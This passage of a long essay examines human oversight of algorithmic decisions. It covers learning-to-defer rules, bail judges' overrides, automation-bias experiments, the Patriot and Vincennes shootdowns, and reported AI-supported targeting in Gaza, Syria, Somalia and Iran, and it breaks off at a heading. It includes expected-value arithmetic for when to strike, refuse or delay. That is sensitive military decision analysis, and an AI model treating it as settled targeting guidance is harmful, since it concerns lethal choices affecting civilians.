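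*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule gives the best trade-off only when the probability estimates are accurate, and reports better results on remote-sensing images with a separate threshold for each class. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) explains that the rule also assumes the person who receives the case is always right.

*Learning to defer* drops that assumption. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier together with a "rejector," which decides whether the classifier or the expert should answer. Ideally, the rejector compares their chances of being right in each case. Deferral helps only where the expert does better than the model, as *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) emphasizes, so uncertainty alone is not a good reason to defer. If an image is so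 blurred that the classifier has a 60 percent chance of being right and a human reviewer 55 percent, referring it to the reviewer makes a correct answer less likely.

The expert's chance of being right can change too. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) extends the rule to experts whose reliability varies over time. Suppose a classifier labels 75 percent of certain images correctly, while a reviewer labels 85 percent correctly early in a shift and 65 percent after ten hours. The rule would send these images to the reviewer only early in the shift. With decision support, a human still has to make the final decision, so the force would need a rested reviewer or have to postpone the strike.

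As with the cloudy satellite images, rules that refer only low-confidence cases to a person miss those in which the software is confidently wrong. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. It may learn to rely on color alone and label a white dog a cat with high confidence. Chow's rule would not refer that picture to a person.

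These errors can be common. In *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) tested a classifier for 50 types of aircraft on 50 other types. Among images of the unfamiliar types with a confidence score of at least 0.9, a standard score threshold accepted 87 percent as known aircraft. With an older, less accurate image model, it accepted 48 percent. Their own method, which also checks whether an image is close enough to known examples of the proposed type, accepted 7 percent. But it also rejected about 70 percent of the images of familiar aircraft, which would leave reviewers with most of the work.

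Checks that don't rely on the model's score can find some of the errors it makes with high confidence. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020) describes rules for checking video, such as flagging any object that flickers in and out of view. These rules caught errors in which the model's confidence was as high as the 94th percentile. Lakkaraju and colleagues instead group similar high-confidence cases, have a person check a few from each group, and concentrate further checks where mistakes turn up. A force could investigate some of its highest-scoring names this way and, if several turned out to be phone repairers, search the list for others. But someone has to be able to find out the right answer in each case checked, and that is often very difficult in war.

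### Evidence from bail courts

Bail hearings provide some of the most detailed evidence on how well people override algorithms. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. By law, the judges had to release most defendants while minimizing *misconduct*, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ended. An algorithm scored each defendant on facts such as age and criminal history, and recommended release or detention. The judges also saw information the algorithm did not use, such as the defendant's address and signs of mental illness. They overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of those to detain.

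Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with an estimate of how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest risk scores. They matched the shares because lenient judges may see more misconduct just because they release more people. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, but the researchers could estimate it because the court assigned judges to cases almost at random. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, so their cases showed how such defendants behaved, including those whom stricter judges would have detained.

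On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. About 10 percent of the judges outperformed the algorithm, and the rest did worse. Nearly 70 percent of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The better and worse judges overrode at similar rates and for defendants with similar records. They differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to mental health, drug use and financial resources, and the worse ones to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also became harsher after a defendant in an unrelated case was arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Their release rate fell by about 12 percentage points within two work periods, according to a graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*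 (2024).

All 62 judges had information that the algorithm lacked, so having such information is not enough to make overrides useful. The person also has to know which facts are relevant and how much weight to give them. Angelova and colleagues cite similar findings from other fields. Hiring managers who override recommendations often make worse hires, and doctors' departures from guidelines for one heart condition mostly have no measurable justification. But doctors are less likely than other people to follow medication guidelines for themselves and their close relatives, perhaps because they know more.

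Incentives can change how often people override without making them better at it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing reelection followed more recommendations to detain just before the vote, with little change in misconduct. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases, apparently because the recommendation changed the consequences judges faced for certain decisions. Even without automation bias, a targeting reviewer may likewise approve a name because a rejection would be harder to defend if the man later killed someone.

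The city had tested its bail algorithm on local defendants and updated it several times, whereas military software may be working in conditions unlike its training data, which would leave more mistakes for reviewers to find. But reviewers may also be worse at finding them, because they get less feedback. A judge can learn that a released defendant missed a court date, but a reviewer may never learn whether a man on the list was a militant. Even with about 600 cases per judge on average, Angelova and colleagues could not reliably identify which individual judges were good at overriding the algorithm.

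The study also held each judge's release rate fixed, whereas a targeting reviewer may be right to approve far fewer strikes. If *W* is nine times *B*, striking a random name from a list that is 48 percent correct does much more harm than good on average. Refusing names at random would then improve the outcome, and refusing the whole list would improve it more. So the bail results are stronger evidence about how well people pick out errors than about whether they should have the power to refuse.

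### Whether a legal standard can be a score threshold

Most of these judges did so badly that a fixed score, above which the law permits an attack, may look like an attractive replacement for the reviewer's judgment. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, argues that AI is likely to move the law in this direction. Software cannot apply a phrase like "in case of doubt" until somebody converts it into a parameter, so armed forces will have to decide what level of certainty counts as the absence of doubt. Vestner gives 80 percent as an example and would let the figure vary with the situation, the target and the expected civilian harm, but not fall below 50 percent.

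Vestner also expects this way of thinking to spread from the software to its users. Commanders must currently act as a reasonable commander would, in good faith and on the information available. He expects a standard of statistical certainty to replace this, and thinks allies might agree on common figures, which would make the law more definite.

Armed forces have good reason to write the threshold down. A force that gives its software a threshold has already chosen a number, and lawyers can scrutinize a number more easily than the word "reasonable."

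Others, including Human Rights Watch, have argued that people must always make the decision because the rules of targeting cannot be quantified. The US *Law of War Manual* states that judging whether civilian harm is excessive "does not necessarily lend itself to quantitative analysis," because it often involves comparing unlike things. This is a strong objection to a formula for proportionality, but a weaker one to a threshold for doubt about a target's identity, because a probability can express degrees of doubt.

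A better objection to the threshold is that what is reasonable also depends on what the attacker could have checked. Two officers may have the same accurate estimate of 85 percent. If one could settle the matter in five minutes with a drone but attacks without doing so, that officer has not done everything feasible to verify the target, while the other, under fire and without a drone, may have. Vestner's thresholds could vary with the situation, but no list could cover every available check.

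A threshold also can't account for the broken leg. If a score of 0.95 were legally sufficient, a reviewer who had just seen children going into the building would have no legal duty to stop. A threshold works better as a minimum. For example, a force could forbid planned attacks below 90 percent and still require reviewers to verify every target above that level. Vestner's minimum of 50 percent is too low, for the same reason that Ferzan's more-likely-than-not standard is.

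### When to refuse, delay or approve a strike

Because the law presumes that people are civilians in case of doubt, a reviewer who finds nothing wrong with a recommendation does not yet have a reason to approve it. There are good grounds for an override to refrain when:

- A fact that the software did not use makes it much more likely that the target is civilian. The fact should be specific enough for another officer to check, like the patrol's report of water pipes.
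- The software is working in conditions for which nobody has tested it, and the remaining evidence would not justify an attack.
- The software's label does not match the legal category. A man may well belong to the armed group, for example, but work as a civilian clerk.

An override to strike requires more than an override to hold fire. The officer needs strong, independent evidence that the target is lawful, such as seeing gunfire from a building that the system has flagged as a mosque. The other targeting rules still apply, and for a hospital they normally include a warning before the attack.

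Delay is best when a check could change the decision and the target will probably still be there afterward. Suppose the probability is 85 percent, *B* is 1 and *W* is 9. Striking now has an expected value of 0.85 − 0.15 × 9, or −0.5, and refusing has a value of 0. Suppose an hour of surveillance would reveal signs of civilian life for 80 percent of civilians and 5 percent of members. If no such signs appear, the probability rises to about 96 percent. With a 10 percent chance that the target leaves in the meantime, waiting has an expected value of about 0.48.

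If the probability starts at 95 percent, waiting is still better than striking now, with a value of 0.73 against 0.5. Waiting becomes worse only if the target is likely enough to escape. With a 50 percent chance of escape, for instance, the value of waiting falls to 0.41. A vague unease is weak evidence by itself that the target is civilian, but it can also justify a short delay if there is something the reviewer can check.

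Approval is reasonable when engineers have recently tested the scores under similar conditions, including among people above the threshold, and when evidence from a different source supports the identification. The reviewer should also have current information about the target and no feasible check left that might change the decision. The strike must still be proportionate. If all of this holds, a reviewer who refuses only because of a hunch about the same data is probably making the same kind of override as most of the bail judges.

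## How people respond to machine advice in experiments and accidents

Reviewers improve a target list only if they reject the right names, and two opposite errors can prevent this. *Automation bias* means following machine advice more than its accuracy warrants, while *algorithm aversion* means rejecting machine advice that is better than one's own judgment. The same person can make both errors, so one cannot tell from the number of overrides how common either error is. Researchers usually study these errors by setting the accuracy of the advice people receive and recording who changes their answer.

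### Cadets and civilians

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a May 2025 experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, which trains US Army officers. The cadets had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. They began with five untimed practice rounds, in which they were told whether they were right. In the next ten rounds, they had ten or seven seconds and could see only part of the aircraft. In most of these ten rounds, each cadet answered, received advice and could then change the answer.

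The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. A cadet might read in one round that the source had "undergone extensive testing and training" and in another that it was still being tested and trained. Kahn and colleagues randomized the source, the description and whether the advice was correct, so advice from a "tested" source was no more accurate than any other. About half of all the advice was wrong.

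The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in an earlier survey. All were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which the visible features were enough to work out the right answer.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to follow wrong advice ("automation bias") | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
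| Did not switch after correct advice ("algorithm aversion") | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The percentages in the table are shares of all these rounds, including rounds with correct advice. When the AI advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8.3 percent of the time and the public about 18.2 percent, according to a statistical model that adjusts for differences such as age, sex and trust in AI. The cadets still did much better, but they followed wrong advice about twice as often as the 3.9 percent suggests.

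The figures for algorithm aversion have a more serious problem. If half of the 516 rounds had correct advice, the cadets "rejected" it in 229 of about 258 rounds, or 89 percent. More likely, the count includes cadets who had already given the right answer and so had no reason to switch. The paper describes limiting the test to advice that contradicted the first answer. But 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so there would have been about 524 rounds with AI advice of any kind, close to the reported 516.

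The cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right. If they did as well in the easier rounds, about 199 of the 258 pieces of correct advice confirmed their own answers. Of the remaining 59, they followed 29 and rejected 30. Aversion would then have occurred in about 6 percent of all rounds rather than 44 percent. This estimate is rough because the practice rounds had no time limit. But it means that the reported figures do not show that cadets and civilians are equally averse to algorithms, or that aversion is more common than automation bias.

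The cadets also responded to how thoroughly the source was said to have been tested. They switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when told it had been extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when told testing was still under way. The matched members of the public switched in 11.7 and 11.4 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high as its text does, so the contrast between the groups is more dependable than the exact percentages. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. That response would be sensible if the descriptions were true, but it did not help the cadets in this experiment. Officers who rely on reports of testing can be misled if the tests were poor or were done in different conditions.

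West Point teaches its cadets about AI, which may explain why they did better than the public. They were also more skeptical, with more disagreeing than agreeing that AI is generally more accurate than humans, while the public clearly leaned the other way. But after controlling for group membership, neither trust in AI nor knowledge and experience of it predicted who followed wrong advice. The cadets were also volunteers from one country, mostly men, and took the test three years after the public did. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training made the difference.

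### What makes people change their answers

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey of about 9,000 adults in countries including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Respondents changed their answers in 23 percent of the cases where they received advice. With two possible answers and random advice, about half of the advice will match a person's first answer. If almost nobody switched after advice that agreed with them, people switched in nearly half of the cases where it disagreed.

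The predicted switching rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among beginners, since a little familiarity with a technology may lead people to think they understand it before they know its limits. The switching rate alone is not enough to confirm this, because a person may switch from a wrong answer to a right one. In a separate analysis of respondents who had little confidence in their own ability, those with more AI background made better use of an algorithm's corrections.

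People who had done well in practice were less willing to change their answers. Those with no correct practice answers switched in over 25 percent of rounds with AI advice, compared with 18 percent for those with a perfect score. Overall, people also switched more often when the source was described as well tested, but for AI advice, this description made little difference to people who distrusted AI in general. People switched about three percentage points more often in harder rounds. Those rounds had both less time and fewer visible features, so the result does not show the effect of time pressure alone.

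People deferred more often in two experiments that Holbrook, Holman and colleagues reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight images in about five seconds, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

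The first experiment had 135 participants, who met the robot in person or as a projection, and the second had 423 online. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answers 58 percent of the time in the first experiment and 67 percent in the second. Their accuracy in these cases fell from 72 to 54 percent in the first and from 65 to 41 percent in the second. Because there were only two possible answers, the robot was wrong every time it disagreed with someone who was right. Participants would have done better to ignore it, but they got no feedback that would have shown them this, although the robot had told them it could make mistakes.

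A humanlike robot had only slightly more influence than a plain machine that displayed its answer as text. Participants were more likely to change their answer to match the robot's if they thought it was intelligent or were unsure of their first answer. They were less willing to change an answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, which suggests some reluctance to kill even in a simulation.

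These reversal rates count only disagreements, so they are not directly comparable with the much lower 23 percent in the aircraft survey. Counted the same way, the survey's rate would be up to about 46 percent. The drone participants also had less to check the machine's advice against. They had only a fading memory of a symbol, whereas survey respondents in the easier aircraft rounds could compare the picture with a guide. A targeting reviewer who sees only a name and a score can check even less than the drone participants could.

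The robot also changed how sure people were, though whether it agreed with them was random. On a scale of 0 to 100, participants who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident when the robot agreed and 8 or 9 points less confident when it disagreed. A reviewer's confidence after seeing the software's answer is therefore poor evidence that the answer is right. Asking for the reviewer's judgment first would at least record it before the software influenced it.

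None of these experiments showed people a numerical score. They provide some evidence about how people respond to a claim that software is well tested, but not about whether a reviewer treats a score of 0.95 differently from one of 0.80. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task did not resemble real military procedures, and call for studies with trained personnel.

### Whether a person and a machine do better together

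Even someone who avoids gross automation bias may make the final decision worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while people and AI tended to do better together at creating content, such as text.

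According to MIT Sloan, combining people with AI was most promising where people outperformed the AI. Where the AI was better, giving people the final say tended to lower accuracy. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) describes an experiment on spotting fake reviews in which the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time and adding a human decision-maker made the results worse. Most of the bail judges' overrides had a similar effect.

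The comparison is with the better partner, so a combination can do worse than that partner and still beat the weaker one. According to the abstract reproduced by The Living Library, the experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, and AI has improved greatly since then. Better software could make human corrections less useful, at least in conditions like those in its training data. Sparing a fighter and killing a civilian also count equally as mistakes when accuracy is measured, so human review that lowers accuracy may still be worthwhile.

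### Military users and higher stakes

Kahn and colleagues describe their cadet study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They call for similar experiments with noncommissioned officers and mid- or late-career officers. Experience could help these officers notice implausible advice, but years of using reliable equipment could also make them less inclined to check it. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. The experiments with random advice could therefore understate the danger of software that is nearly always right.

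In *Robots in the moral loop*, a more recent field study of military ethical decisions, participants who received a robot's advice often questioned whether it understood morality. One called the robot "useful for intel" but did not particularly trust its advice. Some agreed with its recommendation but gave their own reasons, such as wanting fewer deaths. This suggests that people may resist a machine's moral advice more than its identification of an object. But people's stated reasons are weak evidence of how much the advice influenced them, because someone may adopt a recommendation and only afterward find an independent reason for it.

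A cadet who misidentified an aircraft in the experiment also harmed nobody. Military accidents provide evidence from cases with real consequences, but investigators cannot randomize the advice people received.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a US Patriot air-defense battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The operators were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming directly at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, to which a friendly aircraft's transponder should reply automatically. They got no response and fired in self-defense, according to the UK Ministry of Defence summary of the inquiry.

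The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without the crew noticing, FlightGlobal (2004) reports. Its silence was therefore consistent with either a missile or a friendly aircraft whose equipment had failed. The missile battery was also operating separately from the wider air-defense network because of its communications equipment, according to FlightGlobal.

The classification error began long before the flight, with the criteria programmed into the Patriot for recognizing anti-radiation missiles. According to an analysis on The Cove, an Australian Army website, these criteria covered a wide range of such weapons worldwide. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the threat known to exist in Iraq. In a statement to Parliament, the defense minister Caplin (2004) also listed rules of engagement that were too weak to protect a friendly aircraft from such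 a mistake.

The crew had about one minute to decide. Patriot crews trained to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system," according to paragraphs of the official summary reposted in a forum thread, *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*. If this crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew thought a missile was about to hit them, so waiting seemed unsafe. Their mistake fits the pattern of automation bias, though the force had taught them to respond this way and had given them little other information.

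In a separate accident that year, a Patriot system misclassified a US Navy aircraft, someone approved the launch, and the missile killed the aircraft's pilot. An incident database lists the case alongside The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004). Horowitz and Kahn attribute both accidents to a chain of human and machine failures that began with an automated error and included a military practice of favoring the automated settings. In both cases, a human decision followed the wrong classification but did not prevent the deaths.

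### The USS Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar tracking with displays and weapons control. Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion, saying that Aegis correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected that identification. The US Department of Defense's official inquiry, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), does not support this description.

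Aegis did not identify types of aircraft. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the inquiry that identifying them was still a matter for human judgment. The system correctly recorded a track that climbed steadily after takeoff and sent a transponder code in Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use. These data were consistent with an airliner but did not prove that the aircraft was one. An operator first labeled the track "unknown-assumed enemy" because the aircraft had left an airport that Iran's air force also used.

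The crew then came to believe the approaching plane was an F-14 fighter. The officer responsible for identification saw a Mode II signal, which only military aircraft use, and connected it with the plane. But the officer's device was probably still listening near the airport, where a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the signal. Aegis itself never attached a Mode II signal to the airliner's track. One officer called out that the plane might be a commercial aircraft, and Captain Will Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this, but the F-14 label did not change.

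The second error concerned altitude. In the last minute or so, a petty officer repeatedly reported that the plane was descending toward the ship, although the system showed it climbing through 12,000 feet. The captain's main adviser on air threats passed the reports on without checking the display directly in front of him. He later said of the people who made the reports, "I had no reason to doubt them." Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which someone who expects an attack unconsciously distorts new information to fit that expectation.

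The crew was under severe pressure. They were fighting Iranian gunboats, one of the ship's guns had jammed, and sharp turns were throwing books and equipment to the floor. The plane's pilot did not answer repeated radio warnings, though he was probably not listening to the emergency frequency. Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat. He had planned to attack at 20 nautical miles but waited until the plane was about 10 miles away.

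It is unclear how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, who headed the US command for the region, thought the final report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it probably had not settled the matter, because the plane was still approaching and had not answered. The inquiry concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's system.

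The US military was investigating its own ship, and Iran did not provide the plane's flight recorder, which are reasons for caution about the inquiry's finding that nobody aboard the ship was culpable. Its account of the flight is better supported, because the Vincennes's data tapes matched testimony from a nearby frigate, the Sides. Some of the frigate's crew thought the plane was a commercial flight, and its captain judged that it did not threaten his own ship. The inquiry's account also contradicted Crowe's first public statements. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that he had described the plane as diving and outside the normal air corridor.

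The Vincennes crew is therefore a poor example of algorithm aversion, since the system made no recommendation for them to reject. They attached a stray signal to the wrong aircraft and trusted what a colleague said over the numbers on their own screens. More skepticism toward the machine might have helped the Patriot crew, but the Vincennes officers needed to check each other's claims against the machine's data. The ship's large displays, which Rogers and his senior officers used, could not show altitude in real time. The inquiry recommended adding altitude to them, and Crowe suggested that they also show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

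## What human review did in Gaza, Syria, Somalia and Iran

The officers on the Vincennes could have corrected their mistake by reading numbers already on their screens. People who review AI-supported strikes have often had less information or less time. Neither Israel nor the United States has published its full records of the best-known cases, which come from Gaza, Syria, Somalia and Iran, so the evidence comes mainly from anonymous officials, journalists, satellite images and groups that document casualties.

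| Case | What the software produced | What the human had | Time for review | Could the human refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza, from October 2023 | A rating for nearly every resident and a list of suspected militants | Reportedly little more than the name and a way to check the person's sex | Reportedly about 20 seconds | Yes, but with little to base a refusal on |
| Barisha, Syria, 2019 | A detection of a vehicle | Not public | Not public, but probably short | Yes |
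| Somalia, from December 2017 | Detections in drone video | Not public | Not public | Presumably |
| Minab, Iran, 2026 | Disputed, perhaps nothing | An old record that labeled the site as military, and a warning that such records were out of date | Weeks of planning, with a usual final check in the last 24 to 48 hours | Yes |

### Lavender and "Where's Daddy?"

Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from an April 2024 investigation in *+972* by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham. He interviewed six anonymous intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They described Lavender as software that rated nearly every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. In the first weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people.

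That number depended on the threshold, which the army could change, and on whom the army counted as a Hamas operative. One officer recalled that when the army used a broader definition, the software began to flag police officers and civil defense workers, who are normally civilians under the law. Another source said the training data included civil defense workers as examples of operatives. The software could therefore give a high rating to someone who fit the army's definition but whom the army had no right to attack.

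About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that 90 percent were correct. The army then let officers treat the listed people as targets without asking why the software had chosen them. The reported 10 percent error rate is a false discovery rate, so it would mean about 3,700 wrong names in a list of 37,000. But it applies only to the threshold and definition in use when staff drew the sample. If the army later lowered the threshold, the share of wrong names probably rose.

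The officers said a reviewer spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that it belonged to a man, since the armed groups had no women in their military wings. Hearing the person's voice could be enough to confirm this. One officer described having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval."

This check could catch only one kind of error, a woman listed by mistake. Even if half of the 3,700 wrong names were women and reviewers caught them all, the list would go from 90 percent correct to about 95 percent, with 1,850 civilian men still on it. The real gain would probably be smaller, because software that has learned from mostly male examples would flag far fewer women than that. Abraham's sources said that the wrong names included relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. Nearly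 all the men among them would have passed the check.

A second program, called "Where's Daddy?", tracked the marked men and alerted officers when one of them came home. The army often bombed the house at night. According to the officers, hours could pass between the alert and the strike, and the army did not always check again that the man was there. Some strikes killed a family while the target was elsewhere. If 90 percent of the men on the list were militants and one man in five had left by the time the bomb fell, the target would be a militant who was at home in only 72 percent of strikes (0.9 × 0.8). A reviewer who confirmed only the name could not tell whether the man had left.

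The officers also said that the army had stopped checking whether the intended man was dead after strikes on junior militants. If so, reviewers would have had little chance to learn which of their approvals were mistakes.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. The denial about AI is hard to reconcile with a 2023 talk that the *Guardian* later reported. In it, an officer who led AI work in Israel's signals intelligence unit described software that starts from known militants, searches for similar people and ranks them.

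Later reporting casts doubt on how common the brief check of a target's sex was. The *Washington Post* reported in December 2024 that the army had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, and reduced this to one at the start of the war. Some soldiers in the division responsible for Gaza reportedly attacked people without any such confirmation. If this is right, practice differed between units, and many reviewers were supposed to look for evidence that the software had not produced. The 20-second figure is best understood as the time some officers took early in the war, not as a measured average.

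Looser rules also contributed to the deaths. Abraham's sources said the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and the *New York Times* later reported an order from the first day of the war that allowed officers to risk up to 20. Even identifying the militant correctly would not have protected the neighbors. No outsider has seen the ratings, the sample or the records of rejected names, so nobody can say how many of the dead a longer review would have spared.

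### The vehicle in Barisha

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 meters away, three farm laborers were driving home from an olive press. Helicopters fired on their vehicle, killing two of them, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The third, Barakat, lost his right arm.

Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the casualty-recording group Airwars, that most US surveillance was focused on the compound and that Maven's software detected the vehicle after people had missed it. The ground commander then called in the attack. Maven's part in the raid became public only in 2026, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. The evidence for the deaths is much stronger than for what the software did, because the survivor gave NPR his account within weeks.

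The software may have made no mistake, since there was a vehicle. It apparently did not assess whether the men inside were fighters, so the commander had to decide that during a raid, when an unknown car could have carried a bomb or reinforcements. The better the software is at finding objects, the more often people have to judge whether an object is a threat. If the software had not detected the vehicle, the men might have driven on, although a helicopter crew might have seen it anyway.

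The commander could have refused, but it is unclear what he knew about the vehicle or how long he had to decide. The US military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation and never released the results.

Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 suggest how much checking Maven's detections needed. Air Force Times reports that the software identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent of the time in conditions such as bad weather, compared with 84 percent overall for human analysts. The software has probably improved since. These averages are consistent with the Barisha account, because a program less accurate overall can still notice a vehicle while every analyst is looking somewhere else.

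### Civilian deaths in Somalia

In December 2017, Maven reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia, where US special forces were stationed. US forces had by then been conducting raids and drone strikes in the country for over a decade, mainly against the armed group al-Shabaab. Maven's developers had trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia before deploying it there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars such as Iraq and Afghanistan.

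Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, The Intercept's version of the investigation, that civilian harm increased after Maven arrived, and finds no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate. Shabibi could compare only time periods, not strikes with and without Maven, because the number of strikes that Maven aided remains classified.

In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Strikes there no longer had to meet the Obama policy's standard of near certainty that no civilian would be hurt. Amnesty International counted 34 US strikes in the last nine months of that year, more than in the five years from 2012 to 2016 combined. The monthly rate rose more than sixfold before Maven could have had much effect. Any comparison of the periods before and after Maven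 that includes 2012 to 2016 will partly measure the effects of the new rules and the higher strike rate.

A fairer starting point is the nine months after the rules changed, when there were 34 strikes, or about 3.8 a month. US Africa Command reported 47 strikes in 2018, or 3.9 a month, and 63 in 2019, or about 5.3 a month. If each strike had been as dangerous to civilians as in late 2017, monthly civilian deaths would have been about 4 percent above that period's level in 2018 and 39 percent above it in 2019. More frequent strikes alone could not explain a much larger increase, but Maven would be only one of several possible explanations. For example, commanders may have become more willing to use their new authority, or al-Shabaab may have moved closer to civilians.

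The counts of civilian deaths are uncertain. In March 2019, Amnesty concluded that just five of the US strikes in Somalia had killed 14 civilians. Africa Command had acknowledged no civilian deaths from any of its strikes there. Because so few deaths are recorded, one more investigation in a single village can noticeably change the trend.

The Somali evidence therefore does not establish that Maven caused the additional deaths. It is better evidence against the claim that such software reduces civilian harm by itself, since a large reduction should have been visible even with more strikes. It is little help in assessing human review, because there is no public information on what reviewers in Somalia saw or how often they rejected a detection.

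### The school in Minab

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli campaign against Iran, three missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Between 170 and 264 students were there, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*. After the first missile, the principal reportedly moved students into a prayer room and called parents to collect them. The second missile hit that room. The evidence points to Tomahawk cruise missiles, which only the United States is known to use in this war.

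The school building had once been part of the neighboring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up between it and the base, the watchtowers came down, and the school gained public entrances, a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. The school also had an online presence for years. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the main US target database, still listed the building as part of the base.

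An analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool. That tool had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites the *Los Angeles Times*. Staff reviewed the building several more times without updating its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. In 2020, a congressional watchdog had reported long-standing problems with the system.

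According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), people normally look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for computer vision software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone requested this comparison for the school. A reviewer with an old image and a record that agreed with it would have had little reason to ask. The procedure has the same weakness as a rule that sends only low-scoring cases to a person, because an error made with high confidence does not look like an anomaly.

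An additional, optional step called target vetting tests the intelligence behind a target. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, reviewed its targets beforehand, but it is unclear whether it vetted them. One former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign.

Reviewers cannot override a recommendation on the basis of information they never receive. A reviewer in February 2026 would not have found the analyst's note by spending another hour on the same file. Someone would have had to connect the two systems, update the entry, or compare the file with a current image or a public map.

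### The warning that did arrive

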